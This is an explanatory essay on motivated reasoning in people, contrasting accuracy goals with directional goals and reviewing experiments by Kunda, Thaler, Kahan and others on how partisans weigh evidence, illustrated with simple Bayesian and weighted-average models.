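# When People Reason for Accuracy and When They Reason for Their Side

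## Accuracy goals, directional goals and what it means to switch

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a person's wish for one particular conclusion outweighs the wish to get the answer right, and biases the answer. Psychologists and political scientists have looked for it in how people read medical results, judge strangers and take sides on policy. Suppose a defender slides in, a striker falls, the referee gives a penalty, and a supporter of the defending team watches the replay. If she wants to know whether the defender touched the ball first, she has an accuracy goal, which is the aim of reaching the correct conclusion, whatever it is. She has a directional goal, the aim of reaching one particular conclusion, if she wants the referee to be wrong. Most supporters in her position probably have some of each.

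Her directional goal comes from her team, so if it steers her thinking, her reasoning is allegiance-serving, meaning it aims at the conclusion that fits her group. Many directional goals don't involve a group. A heavy coffee drinker may want a report on the dangers of caffeine to be wrong simply because she likes coffee.

Researchers use the word "motivated" in two senses, which causes some confusion. Leeper and Slothuus, in *Political Parties, Motivated Reasoning, and Public Opinion Formation*, use it for reasoning aimed at any goal, including accuracy, and object to treating it as a synonym for "biased". Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, observe that most researchers reserve the term for cases where directional goals dominate, which is the sense given above.

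### How a goal gets into the reasoning

The standard account comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. Before her paper, psychologists had argued for years about whether motives affected reasoning at all. Critics in the 1970s had pointed out that a person who rejects bad news about herself may do so only because it seems implausible given what she already believed. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) replied that the field lacked a mechanism by which motives could affect reasoning, and proposed one. In her account, both kinds of goal influence which beliefs and methods of thinking a person brings to a problem. Someone with an accuracy goal uses those that seem most appropriate, while someone with a directional goal uses those most likely to produce the conclusion she wants.

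The supporter comes to believe that the referee was wrong without deciding to. She remembers that he missed an obvious handball last month, recalls something in the rules about playing the ball, and notices that the camera angle is poor. All of this may be true, but without realizing it, she has left out what she knows that supports his decision.

Some of Kunda's most direct evidence came from experiments on memory. She, Sanitioso and Fong led some participants to believe that introverts do better in life and others to believe that extraverts do, then asked them to recall their own past behaviour. Participants in the first group tended to recall introverted behaviour first, and they recalled more of it and did so faster.

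Goals can also affect which rule people choose. Ginossar and Trope used a puzzle in which a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. Participants learn how reliable the witness is and how common green cabs are, but they typically ignore how common the cabs are. When asked to answer as the lawyer for the green cab company, participants did use this figure, and they gave much lower estimates of the chance that the cab was green when green cabs were rare. Kunda left open whether the "lawyers" had looked for a rule that helped their client or had just thought harder and found a good one. Either way, playing an advocate led people to use a relevant statistic that they would normally have overlooked, so a directional goal doesn't always make reasoning worse.

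What people want to believe also affects how much proof they demand. Molden and Higgins, in *Motivated Thinking*, describe an experiment in which Ditto and colleagues told every participant that they had tested positive for a fictitious enzyme. Half learned that the enzyme was good for their health and half that it was bad. Participants with the bad news largely dismissed the test when they heard that its false-positive rate was 10 per cent, and thought it only somewhat more valid when the rate was 0.05 per cent. Participants with the good news judged the test highly valid at both rates.

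In Kunda's account, people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion only if they can, so they aren't free to believe whatever they please. Gilovich's work on sports fans shows this limit. When he drew fans' attention to a fluke that might have decided a game, supporters of the losing side recovered their faith in the team and thought it more likely to win a rematch, while supporters of the winning side hardly reacted. But when there had been no fluke to excuse the loss, the losing side's supporters did lose faith.

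Fans of two different teams may have held different views of those teams all along, as Kunda conceded. An experiment she ran with Klein avoids that problem by randomly assigning participants to expect a man as either their partner or their opponent in a trivia game. They then watched him get a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Those who expected to play against him rated his ability lower. They could not ignore a perfect score, so they still rated him above average, but they decided that the average student was rather good at this sort of quiz and that luck played a larger part in it.

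Kunda called the case for her mechanism "by no means ironclad", and later research has supported some parts of it better than others. Selective memory looks weaker than her account suggests. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found people remembered welcome information only slightly better overall, with results that varied considerably between studies, and newer work in which memory often played no prominent role. One plausible reason is that a loyal supporter may need to remember awkward facts in order to answer them. The clearest evidence is that motivation affects how people evaluate information once they see it. Researchers have not settled whether people apply a different kind of scrutiny to unwelcome evidence, just more of it, or both.

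Kunda also considered the possibility that the wish to reach a conclusion affects only which question people ask themselves. A team's supporter might ask "was the referee wrong?" where a neutral viewer would ask "was that a foul?" The bias could then come from an ordinary habit, since people testing an idea tend to look for instances that fit it. Some evidence supports this. People judge research more harshly when it contradicts their views. Lord, Lepper and Preston found that telling them to be objective and unbiased made no difference, but asking how they would have judged the same study had it come out the other way eliminated the bias.

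Motivating people to be accurate helps only if they have a better method available, recognise it as better, and think to use it. Molden and Higgins add that people may be unaware of a bias or not know how to correct it, and in such cases more thought can produce more error.

### One scale or two

Suppose the supporter has enrolled on a refereeing course and must write up the penalty decision as an exercise. She cares more than before about getting it right, but she may care just as much about her team.

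Hutmacher and colleagues hold that accuracy goals and directional goals are separate. Someone who strongly wants the accurate answer may also have a strong or weak wish for a particular conclusion. They contrast this with a view they attribute to Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, that the goals are opposite ends of one scale. On that scale, the more a person wants a given conclusion, the less she cares about being objective. Hutmacher and colleagues prefer to treat the goals as separate because people often hold several goals at once, including contradictory ones, but they say the rest of their analysis would stand on either view.

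An older experiment reviewed by Kunda gives some support to the idea that the two goals are separate. Berscheid and colleagues had participants watch a taped discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. Participants paid more attention to that person and remembered more about them, as people who wanted an accurate picture would. They also liked that person more than the other two, and the extra attention did not account for the extra liking. Kunda interprets this to mean that they wanted to know what their date was like and also wanted their date to be nice. It is hard to place people on a single scale from accuracy to bias when they become more careful and more biased at the same time.

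Kunda inferred from cases like this that if careful thinking helps people construct justifications, a stronger accuracy goal could increase bias in someone who already has a conclusion in mind. Someone facing serious consequences for being wrong might work harder to prove herself right. This contradicted the common assumption that accuracy goals weaken directional ones, and Kunda noted that nobody had yet seriously tried to set the two against each other in one study. Molden and Higgins could cite only the first few studies of people pursuing several goals together, and Leeper and Slothuus later found that theories about how such goals combine had still received little empirical testing.

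### Switching as a change of weights

A small model makes the idea of switching more exact. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Ask the supporter how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that the referee got the call wrong. Call her answer r. Let t be the answer that the evidence supports and g the answer that her fellow supporters have settled on. She dislikes being far from the evidence and she dislikes being far from her group, so she picks the r that makes this sum as small as possible:

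a(r − t)² + b(r − g)²

Here a is the weight of her accuracy goal and b the weight of her directional goal. Squaring the distances means that one large gap costs her more than two gaps half its size. The sum is at its lowest where its slope is zero, that is, where 2a(r − t) + 2b(r − g) = 0, and solving for r gives:

r = (at + bg) / (a + b)

Her answer is an average of the two positions, weighted by how much each goal matters to her. Say the evidence supports 30 and her group says 70. With a = 1 and b = 3, she answers (30 + 210) / 4 = 60, meaning the referee was probably wrong. If a rises to 9 and b stays at 3, she answers (270 + 210) / 12 = 40, meaning the referee was probably right.

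A pollster who recorded only "right" or "wrong" would count her as having changed sides. But b is still 3, so she wants the referee to be wrong as much as before, and her answer is still 10 points above what the evidence supports. Tripling a again, to 27, would only lower her answer to 34. As long as b is above zero, no finite value of a will bring it to 30.

Switching goals, then, usually means changing how much weight each goal gets, and seldom means replacing one with the other. This fits Leeper and Slothuus's general point that goals fluctuate with time, person and context. It also means that an intervention can do real good without making anyone neutral.

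The answer depends only on the ratio of the weights. If a stays at 1 and b falls from 3 to one third, the supporter also moves from 60 to 40. We can't tell from her answers alone whether she has come to care more about the truth or less about her team, so they can't settle the dispute over one scale or two. Her effort might give a clue. If both weights double, she still says 60, but the matter is more important to her, so she would presumably spend longer on the replay.

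The model leaves out a good deal. Most seriously, it doesn't specify whether r is a belief or only a report. The supporter may be convinced that the referee blundered, or she may think he was probably right but say otherwise because she is sitting among friends in team shirts. Researchers call the second case expressive responding when it happens in a survey. The formula is the same in both cases, but b measures how strongly loyalty influences her judgment in the first and the social penalty for saying something disloyal in the second.

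The model also treats t as a fixed number that the supporter can see. In Kunda's account, a supporter's goals influence which evidence she considers, so her sense of t would drift towards g before any averaging began. It could drift further if the replay were blurred, because that would leave more room for a plausible excuse. Two honest viewers may also arrive at different values of t because they had different priors, or views of how probable the claim was before they saw the replay. And in the formula, increasing a always moves r closer to t, which assumes that Kunda's worry about careful thinking in the service of bias is unfounded.

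Finally, g may be evidence. If her fellow supporters were sitting nearer the pitch, she has a good accuracy reason to listen to them. Leeper and Slothuus make the same point about voters who adopt their party's position on a policy. Some do it out of loyalty, while others use the party as a shortcut because it shares their values and has looked into the details. Both kinds of voters would give an interviewer the same answer.

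To find out what changes the weight people give to accuracy and directional goals, researchers have studied beliefs that signal group membership, payment for correct answers, attention and effort, threats to people's safety or standing, and the audience people must answer to. All of this research depends on being able to tell biased reasoning from honest disagreement.

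## Telling biased reasoning apart from honest disagreement

Two people who both want the truth can read the same study and still disagree afterwards. Suppose Ana thinks it 80 per cent likely that speed cameras reduce road deaths, while Ben thinks it 20 per cent likely. Neither has a preferred answer. They read a new study that favours cameras, and both judge that its result would be three times as likely if cameras work as if they don't.

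Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply in odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, which is 3 here, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Ana starts at odds of 4 to 1 and ends at 12 to 1, or 92 per cent. Ben starts at 1 to 4 and ends at 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. Both have followed the rule exactly. Ben has moved further in percentage points, but he still thinks cameras probably don't work.

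Now suppose Ben distrusts the institute behind the study and thinks it would have published a favourable result whatever the truth. His likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and he stays at 20 per cent. The gap between them has grown from 60 points to 72 since they read the study. An observer who knew that Ben likes to drive fast might conclude that he had dismissed the study because he didn't like it.

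Distrust could even move Ben's belief away from the study's conclusion. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, point out that someone who hears a knowledgeable speaker with opposing interests has reason to do the opposite of what the speaker advises. If Ben thinks the institute is twice as likely to publish such a study when cameras are failing as when they are working, his likelihood ratio is one half, and his estimate falls to 11 per cent.

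Ben may also distrust a source because of what it claims. Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be an expert, who is always right about cameras, or a bluffer, who says yes or no at random. The stranger says that cameras work. Ana expected an expert to say so with probability 0.8 and a bluffer with probability 0.5, so she should now think the stranger is an expert with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 62 per cent. Ben expected an expert to say so with probability only 0.2, so his probability should be 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 29 per cent.

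Researchers disagree about how far this excuses people who discount evidence they disagree with. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) accept that discarding information far from one's prior may be perfectly rational, because such information can seem less plausible. Druckman and McGrath are stricter. They hold that someone with an accuracy goal may distrust scientists in general, but her view of a report's quality shouldn't depend on what she already thinks about its claim. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* takes a middle position, arguing that people who mix their priors with other valid criteria when weighing evidence will still form more accurate beliefs, but more slowly. The case of the stranger supports Lilley and Wheaton, at least where a reader has no other way to check the source.

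Honest people's views can also diverge because nobody can attend to everything. The essay *Ideological Bayesians* describes a professor whose fans remember his insightful comments and whose critics remember his aggression. If the fans keep asking whether he was insightful and the critics keep asking whether he was aggressive, both groups can update correctly on the answers and still polarise.

### What the classic experiments leave open

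In the best-known experiment on biased evaluation, from 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 undergraduates, half in favour of capital punishment and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one supporting the claim that capital punishment deters murder and one contradicting it. The researchers swapped the studies' methods between students, so that each method was paired with the pro-deterrence result for some and the opposite result for others. Students rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing. After reading both, supporters and opponents alike said their original views had become stronger.

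The ratings are what we would expect from people in Ana's and Ben's position. The polarisation is harder to explain, since everyone read both studies, but a student who honestly found only one of them credible would move towards its conclusion. The researchers also relied on students to report how their own attitudes had changed, which people may not judge well.

Many later experiments vary what participants read. In an outcome-switching design, researchers describe the same method as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. The motivated-numeracy experiments use this design, attaching the same figures to opposite political conclusions. In a party-cue design, researchers attribute the same information to one party or the other. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes an outcome-switching experiment by Dan Kahan in which partisans assessed a short test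 of reflective thinking. Some read that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others read that sceptics do. People on the left thought the test was more valid in the first case, and people on the right thought so in the second.

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin and colleagues object to inferring motives from such results. With the point about trust that Druckman and McGrath add, the objection runs as follows:

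1. An experiment demonstrates politically motivated reasoning only if a wish for some conclusion caused the difference in people's judgments.
2. People with different politics tend to differ in their priors and in which sources they trust, as well as in what they wish were true.
3. Switching a study's conclusion therefore also switches whether it fits what participants already believed. Switching the party that endorses it also switches how credible they find the endorsement.
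4. Differences in priors and trust are enough to make people who want only accuracy respond differently.
5. So the difference in responses doesn't identify the motive.

Random assignment doesn't solve this. It makes the two groups of readers similar, but the versions they read still differ in other ways besides how welcome they are. Statisticians call this a violation of excludability, the requirement that a treatment affect the outcome only through the cause under study.

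Druckman and McGrath call the result an observational equivalence problem, because both explanations predict the same data. In one experiment they discuss, Bolsen and Druckman told people about the scientific consensus on climate change. Belief in human-caused climate change rose among Democrats and among Republicans who knew little about politics or the issue, but not among well-informed Republicans, who may have been defending a belief or already had little confidence in climate scientists.

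Data that honest updating can explain are not evidence that people updated honestly, and Druckman and McGrath say that directional reasoning may be common. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Someone who rejects a report because she distrusts the messenger may need only a different messenger, but if she rejects it because she dislikes its conclusion, she needs a reason to want the truth or a way to accept the report without giving up what she cares about.

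### Do opposing sides move apart?

If partisans were simply defending their side, we might expect showing both sides the same evidence to drive them further apart. In 2010 Nyhan and Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction stating that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. Researchers came to call this a backfire effect, and for some years it was a common reason to doubt that political falsehoods could be corrected.

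The backfire effect has been hard to replicate. Wood and Porter tried to produce it on 52 issues, with more than 10,000 participants, and never did. Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* is named for the wider pattern, in which people on opposite sides who receive the same information tend to move in the same direction by similar amounts, so they end up about as far apart as they began. There are isolated exceptions, such as an experiment by Zhou, cited by Druckman and McGrath, in which three of eight messages urging Republicans to support government action on climate change reduced their support and none increased it. Even a genuine backfire wouldn't establish a person's motive, as Ben's fall to 11 per cent illustrates.

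A defender of the theory of motivated reasoning could reply that participants didn't care enough about the issues in these experiments to defend a position. *The Fairest Test*, an essay by a collaborator of Porter and Wood, takes that reply seriously. The essayist was surprised to find that even sceptics' beliefs moved towards the evidence, and wanted to challenge each person on an issue they cared about. Writing a separate argument for every participant was impractical until language models such as GPT-3 could do it.

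Parallel movement is also compatible with a milder bias. Suppose Ben does dislike speed cameras and gives the study half the weight it deserves, using a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 3. His belief still moves towards the evidence, but it rises from 20 to only 27 per cent when it should have reached 43. An experimenter who looked only at the direction of the change would count him as persuaded. The experiments on parallel persuasion do rule out, for most issues and most people, reasoning so biased that contrary evidence has no effect or the opposite effect.

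Ratings of evidence are also a poor guide to belief. In a study by Kunda, which Tappin and colleagues recount, women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. They judged the research more harshly than men and light coffee drinkers did, but they also substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. If Kunda had asked only about the quality of the research, it would have looked as if the bad news had not changed these women's beliefs.

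Updating on evidence doesn't always move people towards the truth, either. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment in which a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory made both liberals and conservatives less likely to believe that scientists agree about climate change. Both groups met the standard of parallel updating because their beliefs moved in the same direction.

### Designs that isolate the motive

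One way around the objection is to fix the strength of the evidence. In the first experiment in *Bayesian or biased?*, 501 Americans rated how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. After each rating they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was right two times in three. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a person who starts at 50 per cent and sees TRUE should end at 67 per cent. Tappin and colleagues compared each person's final belief with the one Bayes' rule gave for that person's prior. Participants who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the Bayesian figure, and there was little evidence that they were more politically biased.

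Experiments of this kind have produced mixed results on whether people update more from good news than from bad. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, lists three that found this asymmetry and five that didn't. People in these experiments respond too weakly to all evidence, welcome or not, and he suspects that this error hides the asymmetry. He therefore gave people messages from which an unbiased reader should learn nothing about the source.

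Participants answered factual questions with a number. For example, they were told that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008 and had to estimate the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Each participant gave a median guess, the number she thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. She then read a message saying either that the answer was greater than her guess or that it was less. The message came from True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong, and she estimated the probability that it came from True News.

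Suppose she guesses 60 and reads that the answer is greater. She thinks this is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, the message came from True News, and if it is false, it came from Fake News, so she has no reason to trust it more or less than the opposite message. Ana and Ben reached different views of the stranger because Ana started at 80 per cent and Ben at 20. Thaler's design, in effect, starts everyone at 50. People who are merely slow to change their minds should also treat the two messages alike. But a Republican may prefer to hear that murder rose under Obama, and a Democrat may prefer to hear that it fell.

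Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of 1,300 people who finished, 987 passed checks of attention and comprehension, and 897 of those preferred one party to the other. On average, these 897 rated a message that favoured their party as 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than one that didn't (standard error 0.6). The gap appeared on eight of nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. This suggests that people trusted welcome messages too much and unwelcome ones too little. Thaler repeated the experiment with new participants a year later and confirmed the result.

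On political questions, participants also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News. Fake News always told them that the truth lay further in the direction they had already erred. We would expect them to trust it more if earlier motivated reasoning had caused some of those errors. Some of the priors in the Bayesian objection may therefore be products of bias themselves.

Average trust was about 62 per cent for messages that favoured a participant's party and 53 per cent for those that didn't. This gap is roughly equivalent to multiplying the odds by 1.2 for a welcome message and dividing them by 1.2 for an unwelcome one. If a motive of that strength acted on Ben as he read the camera study, he would end at about 38 per cent instead of 43. He would be biased, but he would still have moved most of the way to 43. Thaler's result is therefore compatible with parallel persuasion, and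 he expects people with these motives to become less polarised if they receive precise information.

### Objections to Thaler's test

Participants may not have reported true medians. Thaler found similar results among those whose guess lay exactly halfway between the upper and lower bounds they gave, so simple confusion about medians is an unlikely explanation. It is harder to rule out that people first give a hasty answer and then, on seeing the second page, think further and honestly move towards their party's view. Participants spent almost the same time on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds), so Thaler doubts that they thought harder about one kind. But their second thoughts could still have favored their party even if they spent equal time on both.

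Some participants may have answered to support their party rather than to report what they thought. Thaler offered a bonus that depended partly on the accuracy of their answers, and he asked half of them to guess again after the message. They were more likely to revise their guess in their party's direction. He argues that a person who wanted only to make a political statement would have made it in her first guess and had no reason to go further. This argument is persuasive for someone who has one preferred answer, but less so for someone who sides with her party at every opportunity.

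The design also can't separate how strongly people want a conclusion from how readily a given wish distorts their reasoning. Thaler measured which party people preferred and inferred what they would like to hear, rather than assigning the wish experimentally. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that only an experiment that manipulates the desire can distinguish motivated from Bayesian explanations, and that nobody had yet done this cleanly.

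In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) raise a different objection, that real information rarely comes as a statement that the truth is above or below one's guess. Their own test uses ordinary political arguments and relies on another property of Bayes' rule, that the order in which a person learns two facts shouldn't affect what she ends up believing. If knowing her party's position biases how she reads an argument, that position should affect her final belief more when she learns it before the argument.

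Their first experiment used real ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show 1,500 partisans either Democratic supporters and Republican opponents or the reverse. Seeing their own party in favour raised participants' support for a proposition by about 12 points, more than twice the effect of reading a reason in favour rather than a reason against. But the endorsement had no larger effect when it came first. Participants apparently treated it as information, or at least didn't let it bias how they read what came next. The propositions had no strong party identity, however, so we can learn little from this experiment about issues like abortion or immigration.

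In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari gave no party information and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side after reading the background material, people assigned to argue for the proposition ended up 7.1 points more favourable to it than people assigned to argue against it. Learning their side before reading widened the gap by another 4.7 points. This design comes closer to what Merola asks for, because chance determined which conclusion each person had a reason to want. Part of the extra effect may have arisen because people who knew their side early had two occasions to move towards it, first when they learned it and again when they wrote the argument. But beliefs also diverged while participants were still reading, which Little and Nunnari estimate accounts for about half of the extra effect.

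Two other designs compare people's judgments with what they would have said without the motive. *Of preferences and priors* (four studies, 4,010 participants) compares ratings of a piece of research by people who know its result with ratings by people who don't yet know it. Because the result can be legitimate evidence of the research's quality, the analysis also models priors and preferences separately. Lilley and Wheaton present the same information either as fact or as a hypothetical, on the theory that people have less reason to resist information they are only asked to suppose is true. Little and Nunnari report that people updated less when the information was presented as fact, especially when it was unfavourable. The comparison works only if participants believe the information presented as fact as fully as they accept the hypothetical.

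### Tests for a study of switching

Showing that people switch goals is harder than showing that they have a directional goal, because researchers have to show that some condition changes the goal's weight. For example, they might pay half of their participants for correct answers and find that Democrats and Republicans in that half disagree less.

Researchers need to assign the payment at random and give everyone the same information from the same sources. Otherwise prior beliefs and trust in the sources could explain the difference, as they can in the classic designs. Researchers also need to measure each person's belief before and after the evidence, because people's ratings of the evidence's quality can be misleading, as the coffee drinkers' ratings were.

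A smaller gap between the parties doesn't necessarily mean their answers are more accurate. Cautious participants might all move towards the middle of the scale, which would bring the parties together but could leave both further from the truth. Researchers can check answers against the facts, or against a Bayesian benchmark where the facts are uncertain. They can also ask neutral questions. If payment improves answers about latitude as much as answers about crime, it has probably made people more careful in general rather than less loyal to their side.

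The payment may also have changed only what people were willing to say. To find out, the researchers would need another measure of belief, such as a later judgment or choice that depends on the belief and gives people less opportunity to show support for their party.

Even an experiment that passed all these tests could miss motivated reasoning that happened years earlier. If loyalty shaped a person's prior beliefs but did not affect how she handled new evidence, she would update exactly like someone who had reached the same beliefs honestly. Little and Nunnari consider this form of motivated reasoning nearly impossible to detect with any design. They also think it is less worrying in the long run, since people who process new evidence fairly should eventually converge if they receive enough of it.

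## When a factual belief becomes a sign of group membership

An American's view on whether human activity is warming the planet is a much better clue to her politics than her view on whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections. Once people use a belief to tell friends from opponents, anyone who gives it up risks looking like an opponent. The Yale law professor Dan Kahan argued that people respond to this risk with identity-protective cognition, meaning that they credit or dismiss evidence to keep their standing in a group that shares the belief.

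Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, hold that sensible people have good reason to think this way. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. On a few public questions, opposing groups treat opposing answers as signs of loyalty.
2. One person's answer has almost no effect on what happens. However she votes or shops, the climate will be the same.
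3. If her answer is wrong by her group's standards, she can lose her friends' trust and even her livelihood.
4. She is therefore better off reading the evidence in whatever way leads to her group's answer.
5. People tend to do this without noticing, and those who reason best are best at it.

Kahan and colleagues call such thinking expressively rational because it serves a person's interest in showing which group she belongs to. They also think it can be disastrous for society, since a country whose people read evidence this way will be slow to agree on shared dangers.

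### Testing the premises

A person can be wrong about climate change without being harmed by her own mistake, but some other mistaken beliefs can harm the person who acts on them. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, give the example of scepticism about covid vaccines, which became a sign of membership in some conservative American groups although acting on it could be fatal. Many people went without the vaccine. If they were protecting their standing in the group, some of them risked far more than that standing was worth, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people protect their standing because it serves their interests.

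Kahan and colleagues also count only the harm a mistake does to the person who makes it. Suppose a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better policy is worth $100 to each of 100 million people. The expected benefit of her vote for that policy is a thousandth of a cent to her and $1,000 to everyone combined. A voter who cares about other people therefore has a reason to get the facts right, although one belief will seldom change her vote.

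Estimates of how much a person would lose by disagreeing with her group are largely guesswork. Kahan and colleagues write that the impact "could be devastating", but their experiment didn't measure it. A farmer whose neighbours, customers and fellow churchgoers all reject climate change presumably has more to lose than someone with friends in both parties.

The farmer's neighbours also can't punish her for a belief they don't know about. She could accept the evidence in private and keep quiet, so a penalty for speaking up doesn't by itself explain a change of belief. Perhaps sincere belief is easier than constant pretence. But Kahan's participants answered an online survey, where no neighbour could see what they wrote. If they were protecting their standing, they did so out of habit or to protect their own sense of who they were. In that case, people should weigh evidence more fairly once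 they feel secure in some other way, which is the idea behind experiments on self-affirmation.

People can't adopt a belief just because it would benefit them. Someone offered a thousand dollars to believe that handgun bans reduce crime may say that she does, but she can't make herself believe it. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre add that people can hardly protect a belief by knowingly underweighting evidence, since at least part of what they are doing must stay hidden from them. Kahan agrees that the process is unconscious. But a belief's usefulness doesn't prove that an unconscious process will produce it. For example, many people would be healthier if they believed they enjoyed running, yet they still believe they don't.

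One such process, in Kunda's account, is the search for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. People who are good with evidence should find such justifications more easily, so they should be better at holding on to their group's beliefs. Kahan and colleagues designed an experiment to test this.

### The contingency-table experiment

The researchers gave 1,111 American adults a small table of invented results to interpret. Some participants read that a study had compared cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had no ban. The table listed how many cities of each kind saw crime go up over the next year and how many saw it go down:

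| | Crime went up | Crime went down |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether cities with a ban were more likely than cities without one to see crime go up, or more likely to see it go down.

In the table, crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban, or 75 per cent, and in 107 of the 128 cities without one, or 84 per cent, so it was less likely to rise where there was a ban. People tend to compare the 223 cities with either the 75 where there was a ban and crime fell or the 107 where there was no ban and crime rose. Either way, they conclude that bans go with rising crime. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

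Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which made rising crime the right answer. As a control, the rest saw the same numbers presented as results for a new skin cream, with rashes getting better in one version and worse in the other. Each person saw one of the four tables, chosen at random. Everyone also answered nine word problems that measure numeracy, which is skill with numbers and a readiness to use it.

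In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) point out that this task has an advantage because a table has a definite correct reading. Honest people can disagree about how convincing a study is, but even someone who thinks it worthless can work out which conclusion its figures support.

The most numerate Americans should disagree least about the table if Americans disagree about guns because many of them understand evidence poorly, and should disagree most if people are protecting their identities.

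The problem was hard, and 59 per cent of participants got it wrong. In the skin cream version, liberals and conservatives did about equally well. More numerate people did better, but the top tenth in numeracy was the only group in which at least three-quarters answered correctly. In the gun control version, only 57 per cent of that group did.

Answers about guns also split along political lines. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare partisans who had solved three of the nine word problems with partisans who had solved seven. The less numerate partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it supported their side than when it went against it. For the more numerate partisans, the gap was 45 points. The 20-point difference between those gaps is the "motivated numeracy" effect that made the paper famous. Its margin of error was 16 points, so the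 true difference could plausibly have been as small as 4 points.

The gap widened because numeracy helped mainly when the right answer was welcome. Highly numerate conservatives were then 21 percentage points more likely than less numerate ones to find it, and highly numerate liberals were 32 points more likely. When the right answer was unwelcome, the advantage was only 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, and neither figure was clearly different from zero.

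A person of average politics and average numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the table showed crime rising with a ban than when it showed crime falling. Nobody had predicted this result. Kahan and colleagues suspect that many people, whatever their politics, expected a ban to be ineffective. If so, expectations influenced how people read the table even when loyalty gave them no reason to prefer one answer, and prior beliefs could also explain some of the partisan gap.

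### Where the motivation enters

Kahan and colleagues explain their result by proposing that people check the numbers when they dislike their first impression. A liberal who glances at the table above gets the impression that bans go with rising crime. She doesn't like this, so she checks, and if she is good with numbers she finds that the table shows bans going with falling crime. When the headings are swapped, her first impression is that bans go with falling crime. She is content with that and doesn't check, so even if she is good with numbers she misses that the table now shows the opposite.

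A little arithmetic shows why this would make the gap grow with skill. Let s be the chance that a person gets the right answer if she calculates. Let u be the chance that she calculates after an unwelcome first impression, and w the chance that she does so after a welcome one. Assume that anyone who skips the calculation or botches it ends up with the wrong answer. When the right answer is welcome, her first impression is unwelcome, so she is right with probability su. When the right answer is unwelcome, she is right with probability sw. The difference is:

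gap = s(u − w)

Suppose people check 80 per cent of unwelcome impressions and 40 per cent of welcome ones. Someone who calculates correctly nine times in ten will be right 72 per cent of the time when the answer suits her and 36 per cent when it doesn't, a gap of 36 points. Someone who calculates correctly three times in ten will be right 24 per cent and 12 per cent of the time, a gap of only 12 points, even though both people are equally selective about when they check.

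Glüer-Pagin and Spectre say that the numerate liberal who dislikes her first impression has motivation to reason but does no motivated reasoning. Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning as adjusting the weight of evidence according to whether it suits one's identity. The liberal makes no such adjustment when she does a sum, gets it right and believes the result.

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also find a gap in Kahan and colleagues' explanation of why numerate people stop at a first impression they welcome. On that explanation, a person has no reason to calculate unless her identity is threatened. But many numerate participants did the calculation for a skin cream, which threatens nobody's identity, so something must have discouraged them from doing it for guns. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre suggest that participants may have been afraid of what they would find. They liken this to avoiding a news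 source that might carry unwelcome reports, and say that it too involves no distorted reasoning.

The force of this objection depends partly on how we define motivated reasoning. If the term covers any bias that comes from a directional goal, deciding when to stop checking is a clear example, like the reaction to bad news in Ditto's enzyme experiment. A person can get every sum she does right and still end up with biased beliefs because of the sums she leaves out.

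The objection is stronger against Kahan's claim that the numeracy effect is evidence of identity protection. A liberal who expects gun bans to reduce crime has reason to recheck a table that seems to show the opposite, whatever she would like to be true. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre add that numerate people may be better informed about guns, so they may feel more justified in their beliefs and be more ready to doubt a source that contradicts them. The numeracy effect, if it exists, could therefore arise even among people who want only to be accurate.

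### Replications of the numeracy effect

An early attempt to reproduce the effect led to a dispute about what counts as a replication. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning in general but reported that they had "failed to replicate" the numeracy effect. Brandt (2017) replied, on the website of Kahan's research project, that their study provided little evidence for or against the effect. It had 66 participants, all students and 1 per cent conservative, and each solved several problems, whereas Kahan's participants each solved one.

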